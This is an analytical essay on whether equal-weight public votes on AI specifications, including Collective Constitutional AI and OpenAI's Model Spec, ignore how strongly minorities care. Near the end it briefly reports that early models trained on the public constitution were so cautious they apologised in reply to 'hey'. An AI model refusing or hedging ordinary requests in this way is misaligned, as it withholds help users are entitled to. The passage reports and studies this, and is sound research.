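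Angell and Huseby object that Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal equalises the wrong thing. Goodin and Tanasoca want everyone to have equal power over the world, and a vote in France gives more of that power than a vote in Sweden. Suppose a French voter and a Swedish voter both fall in love with Australians and so acquire the same interest in Australian border rules. The proposal would give the French voter the lighter vote in Australia. Angell and Huseby find this unfair because the French voter would then have less say than the Swedish voter over decisions that shape their lives.

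The third scheme, which Angell and Huseby attribute to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, weights people by how far they fall short of what justice entitles them to. Angell and Huseby object that someone slightly short of their due, whom a decision barely affects, could then outweigh someone whose life plans depend on it. This misreads Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, which weights each vote by how much the decision affects the person's interests, adjusted for how badly off they are, so a tiny effect normally gives a tiny weight. Angell and Huseby's stronger objection is that people disagree about justice, and that building one theory of it into the weights takes the question away from the voters.

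Their own scheme could favor the wealthy, since a person with many investments has many interests. They reply that a large sum of money can be a small interest, that other people's interests in housing or recreation may outweigh it, and that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones.

### Fanatics, busybodies and equals

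The most common objection to counting intensity is that it gives power to fanatics. If stronger feelings brought more influence, obsessive people would have more influence than calm ones, and everyone would have a reason to work themselves up. The best reply is to weight preferences by what a person has at stake, so that an obsession with something that barely affects their life gets no extra weight. But a utilitarian who counts preference satisfaction can't use this reply, and has to treat the fanatic's frustration as a loss like any other.

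Simply adding up utilities can let a few people with intense preferences outweigh the many, even when nobody is obsessive. Suppose a rule lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 99 people and raises it by 200 for one person. Total utility rises by 101, so the sum favours the rule even though 99 of the 100 people oppose it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, call this bias towards the strong opinions of small groups fanaticism. A utilitarian can answer that the result is right if the benefit really is that large. Most people would accept 99 mild headaches to save a life. The problem arises when the 200 is only that person's own report and nobody else can check it.

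Some strong preferences are about how other people live. If twenty people would each lose 6 units from knowing that strangers can read irreverent jokes about their religion, adding up intensities lets those twenty stop eighty others from reading jokes they find mildly amusing. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable scheme needs a moral filter for offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would say that nobody else has a stake in what a person thinks, so nobody else should have power over it.

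Such a filter is hard to design. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many preferences about other people are admirable, such as a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's wish for equality. And if the jokes encourage people to attack members of the religion, those members have a stake in who reads the jokes, whether or not they are offended. To count the danger but not the offence, an organiser has to ask people for their reasons as well as how strongly they feel.

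Another objection accepts that intensity matters to utility but denies that it should matter to votes. On this view, equal votes express equal standing, because no citizen's will counts for more than another's on any subject. Goodin and Tanasoca appeal to this ideal when they refuse to give extra votes to people with more interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this ideal supports equal votes only when stakes are about equal. When stakes differ greatly, equal power seems disrespectful to people who must submit to the will of those who hardly care. They say that a country that decides every local question by national vote treats its citizens equally but shows none of them much respect.

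That is a good reply to the principle, but it doesn't settle who should measure the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves refuse to rank adults by moral competence, except below a low threshold, because no ranking would be publicly acceptable and a low official rank would be humiliating. Publicly assessing how much each person stands to lose might also be humiliating, and Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting the information could intrude on privacy. Equal votes avoid both problems, which is a reason to keep them where differences in stakes are small or hard to establish.

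### Adding utilities or multiplying them

One way to limit the influence of an intense minority is to multiply utilities instead of adding them. This method, called the Nash product, selects the option with the highest product of everyone's utilities. If all hundred people in the earlier example start with 10 units, the rule that gives one of them 200 and takes 1 from each of the others reduces the product to less than a thousandth of its original value. The Nash product also avoids the problem with Eli's scale. With his original numbers, the products for plain text, tables and diagrams are 0, 20 and 0. Multiplying his utilities by 10 changes the products to 0, 200 and 0, so tables still win.

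The result depends instead on where each person's utilities start. If Eli's start at 10 rather than 0, the products become 100, 70 and 0, and plain text wins. One person can also veto an option, because if it leaves anyone at zero, its product is zero. And because the scale doesn't affect which option wins, the result is the same even if Eli really does have ten times as much at stake as Dana.

Moore and colleagues asked American adults which method gives better results. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of people differently. The effects were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives, and participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would save the first group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another proposal would save every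 group $51. Adding the savings favours the unequal proposal, by 203 to 153, while multiplying them favours the equal one, by 132,651 to 10,201.

In the main set of scenarios, the researchers collected 216 responses under each of four conditions, all to cases where the Nash product and the sum recommended different proposals. When participants saw only the text, 116 responses (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. Guessing would have matched each method a third of the time. With charts, 67% to 76% of responses matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum, even though one of the charts displayed the sum as an area. The text alone may have been hard to follow. In cases where both methods recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses picked it without charts, compared with 85 or more with them.

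These numbers are good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing for the sake of a higher total, but weaker evidence about intense minorities. The main scenarios used three groups of equal size and only the values 1, 51 and 101. With those values, ties aside, the two methods can disagree only when the sum favours 101 for two groups and 1 for the third, and the product favours 51 for all. So participants chose between a gain for two thirds of the people and an equal split, and never had to stop a small group from dominating a large one. A second set of scenarios, with values drawn at random from 1 to 101, showed the same trend and could include such cases, but the groups were still equal in size.

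Participants also judged known effects, in days or dollars, on people they had never met. They weren't told how much each group cared, so their answers are better evidence about stakes than about strength of feeling. The word "compromise" may have steered them towards options that everyone could accept. Even a perfect survey would show only what Americans find fair. That matters if a decision needs their acceptance, but a utilitarian could still think them mistaken. The choice of method may also matter less often than the argument suggests. When Moore and colleagues applied both formulas to moral dilemmas in which an AI system had weighed the relevant values, the answers differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases.

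### Agreement in place of aggregation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that developers should aggregate preferences at all. Researchers who want AI to serve many people often cite Harsanyi's theorem, but it applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare, which developers seldom collect. Suppose developers survey users about whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. An equal-weight average of their answers may describe their enjoyment well, but it is a poor guide to whether the model should write such stories. That depends partly on writers who weren't surveyed, and on legal and moral considerations that the question didn't cover.

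A similar gap appears when people judge whether a response is harmful. If most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, training on an equal-weight average of their ratings will produce a model that repeats them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the groups that such content harms, who also tend to know more about its effects, or in some cases giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They would also consider giving copyright holders a veto. A utilitarian could adopt any of these measures to raise total utility, because the formula for combining answers need not be the standard for judging the result.

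They also reject aggregate preference as the ultimate goal, partly because no developer has the incentive to build a perfectly impartial AI, and trying to build one would concentrate enormous power. They would prefer that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate norms for it. Where people can't agree, developers could follow norms those people would have agreed to, or let each group run its own system as long as it does little harm to others. They argue that it is easier to agree on a few norms than on how to rank all of humanity's preferences. That is plausible for a rule such as "don't help with fraud", but less so for a default with only two options, where a majority mildly prefers one and a minority desperately wants the other.

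Their preferred form of agreement requires a norm that no one could reasonably reject, an idea they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On the usual reading of Scanlon, people's objections are compared one person at a time and never added together. If eighty people gain 1 each from a rule and twenty lose 3 each, the rule raises total utility by 20, but each of the twenty has a complaint three times as large as anyone's on the other side, so they could reasonably reject it. This test would therefore protect an intense minority more than a utilitarian sum would. To apply it, somebody would still have to establish that one person's loss is three times as large as another's gain.

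## Does the criticism of voting carry over to AI specifications?

Economists and political theorists developed the criticism of equal votes with elections, referendums and committees in mind. Writing an AI specification is different because organisers often ask participants what an AI should do for everyone. The document also contains many principles, some of its rules can vary from user to user, and only a small sample of the people affected takes part.

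### Judgements and interests

In the 80/20 example, a yes vote means the voter would gain. Answers to questions about AI are harder to interpret. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM survey. They were asked to imagine giving an AI model core principles to follow in every task. They could describe traits they believed it should consistently have and name content they didn't want to see. One person could answer with a view about what is good for society, and another with a list of personal dislikes.

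Suppose 80 people out of 100 think an assistant should first tell anyone who mentions chest pain to call an ambulance. The other 20 think this will frighten people who have indigestion. Nobody in the group has a heart condition. If the majority is right, the 20 lose nothing by being outvoted, however strongly they disagreed. A utilitarian then wants to know who is right, and how much each voter cares doesn't matter.

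Equal votes can still be a poor way to find the right answer. Suppose one person judges such questions correctly 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, independently of each other. A majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the first person alone. For a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally likely and both mistakes are equally bad, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. The first person's odds are 9 to 1 and the others' are 1.5 to 1, so her vote should count about 5.4 times as much as each of theirs. This resembles the rule for weighting votes by stakes, with reliability in place of stakes.

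On a question like this, "strongly agree" mostly measures how sure someone is. That is useful only if people who are sure are right more often, and they may not be, since a single vivid news story can make someone certain. Confidence is also a poor guide to how much someone has at stake. A pregnant woman who takes medicine for epilepsy may have more at stake than anyone else in whether an assistant discusses drug doses, but she may tick the middle of the scale because she sees the danger on both sides. If the organiser weights answers by intensity, her answer will count for less than that of a man who never takes medicine but is certain that the assistant shouldn't discuss doses.

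Peter Jones's *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) distinguishes conflicts between people who want different things from conflicts between people who hold different beliefs about whether a policy would work or is proper. Jones accepts that intensity should ideally influence decisions about wants, but questions whether it is relevant to judgements. The article also examines whether pressure groups, vote trading and point voting (in which people spread a fixed number of points over several issues) can be criticised for failing to separate intense wants from strong beliefs. The same worry applies to any scheme that lets people put extra votes on an AI principle, because some of those votes will come from people who would be badly affected and some from people who are merely very sure of their view.

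Kendall and Carey's tired Mr Smith simply wants to stay in and talk, so it would be odd to tell him he is mistaken. But people's beliefs about what an AI should do can be mistaken, which is why Gabriel argues that learning from people's existing choices is not enough to make AI ethical.

The criticism is weaker when voters are asked to judge what is best overall. If the eighty people in the original example know that each of the twenty would lose 6 units under the rule, and vote for what is best overall, they will vote against it. An equal vote then maximises total utility without any measure of intensity. But this depends on the eighty knowing about the loss. Most sighted people have never heard a screen reader read out a diagram made of slashes, so a majority that wants what is best for everyone could still vote for such diagrams. Blind users have the most at stake, and they are the most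 reliable judges here because they live with the result. Their votes therefore deserve extra weight on this question, even if the only aim is to get the right answer.

Many answers mix the two motives. A nurse who says that an assistant should give full drug doses may think both that patients are safer knowing the doses and that she would find the information useful at work. An organiser can't tell how much of her "agree" comes from each motive. Even when the count stays at 80 to 20, the rule's effect on total utility depends on how many people on each side have something at stake. If only fifty of the eighty supporters would gain from the rule, and the other thirty simply think it right, the rule lowers total utility by 70 instead of 40. If all eighty would gain but ten of the twenty opponents have nothing at stake, it raises total utility by 20.

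Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a choice between two responses also doesn't record why someone prefers one, or whether the preference is a personal taste or a view of the public good. Organisers could reduce the confusion by asking people separately whether a rule would make the AI better for them and whether it would be right for everybody. People might still give the same answer to both questions, since most of us find it easy to believe that what suits us is good for others.

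### One vote per principle

A specification contains many principles, so a minority could in theory give way on some and get what it most needs on another. Suppose 100 people belong to five groups of twenty, and each group needs a different protection, such as layouts that work with screen readers or simpler wording for people who read with difficulty. Each protection is worth 6 units to every member of its group and leaves everyone else 1 unit worse off. Assume for now that the same rules must apply to all users.

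| | Five separate votes | One vote on all five together |
|---|---|---|
| Each protection helps a different twenty people | All fail, 80 to 20 | Passes, 100 to 0; everyone gains 2 |
| All five help the same twenty people | All fail, 80 to 20 | Fails, 80 to 20 |

Adopting all five protections would raise total utility by 200 in either row. When each protection helps different people, everyone gains 6 from one and loses a total of 4 from the other four, so everyone votes for the package. When all five help the same twenty people, each of the other eighty would lose 5 and gain nothing. A permanent minority has little to offer in exchange for the majority's support, because the majority already wins every vote.

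Separate votes prevent the trade even when everyone would benefit from it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, for example, people voted on statements one at a time. A participant in such a project can't make her "agree" on one statement depend on how others vote on the next, and she usually can't strike a bargain with strangers or hold them to it. Because the organiser counts each statement separately, all five protections fail, although the whole group would have voted for them as a package.

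This makes a public vote on principles more like a series of referendums than an election. The blog post *democracy elections and referenda* (2007) argues that a referendum works badly for intense preferences because a single issue leaves nothing to trade. People with strong feelings can then gain extra influence only by turning out at higher rates or by paying for advertising to win over people with mild views. The post adds that nearly indifferent voters can help an intense minority because they are easy to persuade, and that the minority is in most danger when most people care just enough to vote without being asked. A pooling project that recruits and pays its participants creates much the same danger, because people with hardly any opinion answer anyway and nobody campaigns for their votes.

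Trading votes can also lower total utility. Suppose each protection is worth only 3 to each person it helps, so that adopting it lowers total utility by 20. If three of the five groups agree to vote for one another's protections, all three pass 60 to 40. Members of those groups gain 1 each, everyone else loses 3, and total utility falls by 60. A single vote on all five protections would avoid this, because everyone would lose 1 from the package and vote against it.

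Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, propose a way for people to show their priorities without bargaining. Each voter gets one ordinary vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any one of them, and the side with more votes wins. Everybody has the same voting power, but a minority can concentrate its bonus votes on what matters most to it. One bonus vote each wouldn't be enough for the five groups, because each group would have 40 votes for its protection against at least 80. Even if no opponent uses a bonus vote on the same proposal, a minority needs more than a third of the voters to win. Smaller groups would need more bonus votes, or a rule that picks the whole list of principles so that each group gets a share in proportion to its size.

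A group that gets its principle adopted may also gain less than it expected. In the PRISM answers, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, while most other values were each mentioned by fewer than a quarter. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources for each claim, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. (The study's labels are a little uncertain, since two people who sorted the same answers into values agreed only moderately well.) A principle such as "be truthful" could pass almost unanimously, and these people would discover only later which meaning the model had learned. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus when they write down a trade-off precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. But colleagues at one company have more in common than a random sample of the public,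 and they can keep talking until they agree, which people voting on short statements can't do.

### Rules that vary from user to user

An election has to produce one government for everyone, but an AI model can behave differently with different people. If a rule affects only the user, the majority and the minority can each have what they want.

OpenAI's specification relies heavily on this. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which even a hint can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has in effect permitted it to swear. The October 2026 update kept the ranking but retired most of the detailed rules on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people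 prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also added guidance on using past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

Some religious conflicts then disappear. A Muslim user can tell the assistant once that he keeps halal, and it can leave pork and wine out of his recipes from then on without changing anyone else's. Nobody has to vote on pork or decide whether his wish is stronger than someone else's liking for bacon.

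The choice of default still matters. Suppose eighty users would each gain 1 unit of utility from an assistant that jokes and swears a little, while twenty devout users would each lose 6. The effort of changing the tone lowers a user's utility by 0.1. The table shows the change in total utility compared with a plain tone for everyone.

| Default tone | Nobody can change it | Everyone who wants to change it does | Half of them do |
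|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes and swearing | −40 | +78 | +19 |
| Plain | 0 | +72 | +36 |

If everyone who dislikes the default changes it, the majority's choice is slightly better. If only half do, the plain default is much better, because it leaves forty people missing a small pleasure, while the majority's default leaves ten people losing 6 each. With these numbers, the majority's default is better only if more than about 87% of the people who want to change it do. An equal vote would choose the swearing default in every case. User settings therefore greatly reduce the problem, but whoever sets the default still has to know something about how strongly people feel.

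A model that notices a user's needs without being told would shrink it further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives this kind of judgement, in situations that instructions don't cover, as a reason for the update. But a model might stereotype users, for example by wrongly guessing from a surname that someone wants halal recipes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against assuming that everyone in a demographic group holds the same view. OpenAI is stricter about opinions than about style. A user can ask for answers from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it expects the user to like it.

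Developers can also keep users from getting the settings they prefer, because developers' instructions outrank users'. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude and trusts that products with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to rivals. Competition does give some weight to intense preferences, because a person who badly needs a feature will switch products to get it. But if five in a hundred customers are blind, a company may decide that keeping them isn't worth a redesign.

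Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three things that researchers mean when they say a model should reflect a diverse public. The model might present the range of views that people hold, follow whichever perspective a user specifies, or give each answer as often as the population would. For the vote on formatting, matching the whole population would be absurd, because a blind user would get a readable answer only 5% of the time. Following each user's instruction solves the problem.

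The public seems to understand this option. In PRISM, many people distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A form that only lets people agree or disagree, or choose between two responses, doesn't record that distinction and can create a conflict that the participants had already resolved.

User settings fail when one person's choice affects someone else. Suppose eighty users would each gain 1 unit of utility from an assistant that writes persuasive messages, and twenty others would each lose 6 from receiving messages tailored to their private fears. Giving everyone a switch doesn't help, because it controls only what a person's own assistant writes, not the messages they receive. The eighty leave it on, the twenty turn theirs off, and total utility still falls by 40.

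A conditional rule can do better here. If nine tenths of the majority's gain comes from ordinary speeches and essays, and all of the minority's loss comes from the tailored messages, a rule that allows the first and forbids the second raises total utility by 72. But someone has to think of that division before the vote. OpenAI's specification already contains a similar limit, committing the company not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. This commitment protects the twenty without counting or weighing anyone's preferences, and according to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 update left it unchanged.

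Mowshowitz also reports a change in the other direction. Users previously could not override the rule that the model must control the side effects of its actions, but now they can do so with an explicit instruction. He regrets this, although when he consulted Claude Opus, an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference. If it does make a difference, it lets users make a choice that may affect other people.

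Content about a group raises the same difficulty as persuasion. If an assistant readily writes false stories in which members of a small religious sect kidnap children, the members can refuse to read them but can't stop their landlords and employers from doing so. Some of the members' loss may be offence at what other people enjoy, which many theorists would not count, but losing a flat or a job counts on any view. And here there may be no condition that separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones, because the same paragraph could appear in a novel or be spread as a rumour.

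In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley proposes taking many such questions away from the majority. He imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, that votes on everything anyone wants to build. The Muslims will probably never get a mosque, even on land they buy. He thinks a good democracy keeps people from imposing one view of the good life on everybody, and he opposes making AI models represent majority opinion for the same reason. The argument is convincing for a mosque, or for a user who wants an assistant that respects her religion, because other people lose little. It doesn't settle what to do about persuasion or rumours, where some people will harm others if everyone is free to choose.

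### People missing from the sample

Almost every adult citizen can vote in a national election, and someone with a great deal at stake can make sure to turn up. But a pooling project asks perhaps a thousand people. If a rare condition affects one person in a thousand, a random sample of that size has a 37% chance of including nobody who has it, in which case no formula for combining answers can give weight to people with the condition.

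Small samples also make intensity hard to measure when only a few people have a lot at stake. Suppose that five people in every thousand would lose 300 units each from a rule and the rest would gain 1, so that the rule lowers total utility by 505 per thousand people. An organiser draws 1,000 people at random, measures everyone's gain or loss perfectly, and adds up the results. In about one sample in four, three or fewer of the people at risk are included, and the sum favours the rule. Weighting by intensity is still much better than an equal vote, which gets the answer wrong practically every time. Interviewing extra people from the group at risk, then scaling their answers back to their share of the population, would make the sum far more reliable.

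Real samples are less representative than random ones. PRISM covered 75 countries and included samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States, but everyone in it was an English-speaking worker recruited online. This excluded people who speak no English, who have the most at stake in how well an assistant handles other languages. Matching a census on age or sex also doesn't guarantee that a sample includes any blind people, and a survey website that works badly with a screen reader will drive them away. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider unrepresentative samples a relatively straightforward problem compared with deciding what to align a model to. That seems right for countries and age groups, but it is too optimistic about groups that are very small or that nobody has thought to look for, and about people who are affected by AI without using it, such as the targets of those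 persuasive messages.

Developers may not notice the omission when they test the finished model. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50%. The error is even easier to miss with a small minority, because a model that is wrong about every member of a group making up 5% of the population is off by only five percentage points overall.

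Open invitations to comment have the opposite bias. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance its new specification strikes. For its 2025 public survey, OpenAI chose whom to ask. People who write in probably care more than average, so an open invitation gives some extra weight to strong preferences. It also favours people who have free time and are well organised, and it excludes those who have never heard of the document.

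### When the criticism applies in full

Equal votes on an AI specification are open to the full utilitarian criticism when all of these conditions hold:

- People vote for what suits them, or they try to judge for everyone but don't know what the minority would lose.
- The minority loses more in total than the majority gains.
- Each principle passes or fails on its own, so the minority can't give up something it cares about less.
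- No condition or user setting would spare the minority, either because other people's use of the AI causes the loss or because the people who need the setting can't find it or aren't allowed to change it.
- The people who would lose took part in roughly their true numbers. If they were missing, the rule may do just as much harm, but giving more weight to strong preferences won't prevent it.

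## Where does a publicly written AI constitution lose intensity?

Collective Constitutional AI met several of these conditions, because each principle passed or failed on its own and the finished constitution applied to every user. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. The two organisations published the votes, the code and a list of their own judgement calls, so readers can follow a strong preference through the process and see where it disappears.

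### Recruiting and voting

Huang and colleagues hired a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools couldn't balance the sample by race. Participants had to say they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this filter because participants in pilots without it had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

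Huang and colleagues recruited a representative sample, so people could not join just because they cared. The researchers had considered recruiting through social media advertisements or groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, which would probably have brought in more people with strong views. A representative sample is better for measuring how many people hold a view, but it contains few members of any small group. The filter also excluded people who have a lot at stake in AI but don't follow news about it, such as a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to handle repair requests.

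Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They could vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure", and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one of their own.

Most of the information about intensity disappears in the voting, because mild annoyance and a ruinous loss are both recorded as "disagree". Passing isn't a reliable sign of indifference either, since a person may pass because the wording is unclear. The scoring formula divides agreements by all votes, so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does. A person who passes because they can't decide therefore counts against a rule as much as someone who would lose 600 units of utility from it.

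Participants cast 38,252 votes. If these were spread evenly over the 275 statements that remained after moderation, each statement would have about 139 votes. A group making up 1% of participants would cast one or two of the votes on each statement, too few to show what the group thinks, let alone how strongly.

Writing a statement takes more effort than clicking, so it is some evidence of how much a person cares, as writing to a candidate is in Hill's model of elections. But people got no extra weight in the vote on statements they had written.

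### Moderation

People submitted 1,127 statements, and the Collective Intelligence Project removed about three quarters of them. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, badly phrased or duplicates, and any that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Changing the model's principles wouldn't enable it to report anything. The moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could.

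These are reasonable criteria, and none of them depends on how much a statement matters to anyone. Someone who lost their savings to a scam might care more about the reporting of crime than about everything else on the list. The moderators had no way of knowing this, and would have had to delete the statement anyway.

Huang and colleagues had also written 21 statements to show people what a suitable one looked like. Some were contested, such as "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". The researchers doubt the examples affected the result much, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them.

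### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues used Polis's group-aware consensus, a score found by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in each opinion group. Polis finds the groups from the votes. It first fills in each vote that a person didn't cast with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces everyone's votes to a point on a flat map, so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides the points into clusters. Here it found two clusters, so the score was

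score = (share of cluster A that agrees) × (share of cluster B that agrees)

A score of 1 means everybody in both clusters agrees, and a score of 0 means nobody in at least one of them does. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which explains the formula, suggests adding 1 to each cluster's agreements and 2 to its votes, so the estimate for a cluster with no votes is one half. With two clusters, a statement with no votes then scores 0.25, and one that only four people in each cluster have voted on scores 0.69 even if all eight agree.

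Scores averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. To set a cut-off, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted a constitution of about the same length and density because they knew their training method worked with one. The lowest score they included was 0.723. The number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how much opposition a public statement could face and still be included.

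### What the score responds to

Suppose 100 people vote on a rule, and each supporter would gain 1 unit of utility from it. The table leaves out the small adjustment for low numbers of votes.

| Who objects | Score | Result at a cut-off of 0.723 | Total utility from adopting the rule if each objector loses 1 | If each objector loses 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty people who form their own cluster | 1 × 0 = 0 | Fails | +60 | −520 |
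| Twenty people, one fifth of each cluster | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | Fails | +60 | −520 |
| Ten people, one tenth of each cluster | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Passes | +80 | −210 |

When the twenty objectors form their own cluster, they can block the rule. In the original example, where each of them would lose 6, blocking it is the right result for a utilitarian. But they could block it just as easily if each would lose only 1, and total utility would then be 60 lower than if the rule were adopted. Even if everyone in the other cluster supports the rule, six of the twenty are enough to block it, because the score is then 0.70.

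Ten objectors spread evenly over the two clusters can't block the rule, and its score is 0.81 however much they would lose.

The middle row shows that the cut-off was demanding. A statement with equal support in both clusters needs about 85% agreement in each to reach 0.723. The Computational Democracy Project writes that the score tends to favour options with 70 to 80% support in every group over options that only the large groups like, but in this exercise even options with 80% support in both clusters would have failed.

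A high threshold can stand in for intensity when an organiser knows roughly how much each side has at stake. Under the formula from Azrieli and colleagues, a threshold of 85% is best when each opponent can be expected to lose about 5.7 times as much as each supporter would gain. Some principles for an AI may well have stakes that uneven. But Huang and colleagues arrived at 85% by counting ideas in another document, so any match with people's real stakes would be a coincidence.

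The score also makes it hard for a minority to get a protection adopted. Suppose the two clusters have 50 people each. Everyone in cluster A agrees with a principle and would gain 10 from it. In cluster B, 20 people agree and would gain 1 each, while 30 disagree and would lose 1 each. Adopting the principle would raise total utility by 490, but its score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so it fails even though 70% of people agree with it. A smaller group that needed the same protection would do no better.

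Blocking a rule also gives objectors only weak protection, because keeping a principle out of the constitution doesn't forbid the behaviour it describes. If the twenty objectors defeat "the AI should joke about religion", the opposite statement will fail too, since the other eighty disagree with it. The model's behaviour then depends on the rest of its training, so it may still tell the jokes.

Which of these cases applies to a real minority depends on how its members vote on other statements. The clustering picks out people who disagree with others on many statements, so it is best at finding minorities that are consistently outvoted and poor at finding people who have one serious problem but are otherwise typical. Blind users, for example, may disagree with each other about politics, free speech and humour as much as sighted users do. They would then be spread across both clusters, and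 their objection to diagrams made of punctuation marks would count like that of the ten people in the table.

Blair and colleagues criticise Polis for relying on a single division into groups, which may miss important disagreements. They also show that the score depends on where the boundary between groups falls. If 60 of 100 people approve of a statement, 30 from each of two groups, the score is 0.36 when the groups have 50 members each and about 0.43 when they have 70 and 30.

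Group-aware consensus doesn't give everyone quite the same influence. If clusters of 80 and 20 people agree with a statement at equal rates, one more "agree" in the small cluster raises the statement's score four times as much as one in the large cluster. People in the small cluster have this extra influence on every statement, even ones they hardly care about.

Blair and colleagues would instead score a statement by dividing people according to their votes on each of the other statements in turn, calculating a score for each division and averaging the scores. This catches more disagreements than one fixed division, and the rankings are more robust when many votes are missing. But the method still uses only approval and disapproval, and a disagreement that shows up on just one of 275 statements would have little effect on the average.

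### Merging and rewording

Huang and colleagues next merged statements that expressed the same idea. Ten about bias and objectivity became four, and three about accessibility for disabled people became one. They wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. They acknowledge that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and they aren't sure they made the right choice. Repetition is mainly evidence of how many people had an idea, so merging removed more information about numbers than about intensity.

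Rewording removed more of the intensity. The training method needs instructions for comparing two responses, so the researchers put each statement into the form "Choose the response that...". They tried to change as little as possible, but this form turns absolute demands into comparisons. "The AI should never sexually harass users" became an instruction to pick whichever response users would be least likely to see as sexual harassment. The word "never" was one of the few ways participants could show that something was not negotiable. The reworded principle has the same form as another on the list, "Choose the response that is more convenient". Only two of the 75 finished principles, on self-harm and on unlawful acts, kept an outright prohibition.

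### How training weights the principles

Huang and colleagues trained a model on the public constitution with the original constitutional AI method. That method picks a principle at random for each rewrite, and Bai and colleagues also picked one at random for each pair of answers the AI judge compared. Varying the principle made the preference model more robust than using the same one every time.

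If each of the 75 public principles is equally likely to be used, each governs about one comparison in 75. The 2022 experiment used 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. At that scale, each principle would govern about 2,400 comparisons, whether it concerned avoiding torture or being convenient.

A theme can still get more weight if several principles express it. Even after researchers merged some statements, nine of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) mention truth, honesty, facts or misinformation, while only one mentions disability. This difference comes from how people happened to phrase their statements and which ones the researchers merged.

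Random draws also determine what happens when principles conflict. The public constitution includes principles favouring the "most creative" response and the "least scary" one. If a user requests a ghost story, the first favours a good story and the second favours a refusal. If both principles are drawn equally often, they produce about as many labels for the story as for the refusal and roughly cancel out. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model, and that choosing them well will need much more human input. They also acknowledge that they didn't weight the statements, although some were probably more important to people than others.

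The Collective Constitutional AI team considered drawing principles during training in proportion to a measure such as group-aware consensus. Among the principles that made the list, the best supported would have come up about a third more often than the least supported. That would have given extra weight to wide agreement rather than strong feeling. But it shows that training could use information about intensity if the ballot collected it, for example by drawing a principle that a few people desperately need three times as often as one that many people mildly like.

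*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* also drew one principle per comparison. It suggests averaging the judge's verdict over all the principles instead, which would take much more computing power. Every principle would then affect every comparison, but with equal weights, a vital principle would still count the same as a trivial one.

Bai and colleagues recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer, not just which answer won, so the verdicts vary in strength. But this probability measures how clearly one answer fits the principle better, not how much the principle matters to anyone. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% and the trained model's responses became too extreme, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With that limit, a gross violation of a principle and a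 fairly clear one can produce the same label.

Two other decisions affected how much the public's principles mattered. Huang and colleagues trained on the public constitution with the same set of requests they used for Anthropic's. They now think this was probably a mistake, because some public principles may have had little to do with those requests. A principle on accessibility has little effect on training if few requests involve accessibility. Their early models were also so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology. To correct this, the researchers reduced the weight of the harmlessness data as a whole. Participants had no say in this weighting, which the researchers write mattered much more than they had expected.

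### What the trained model did

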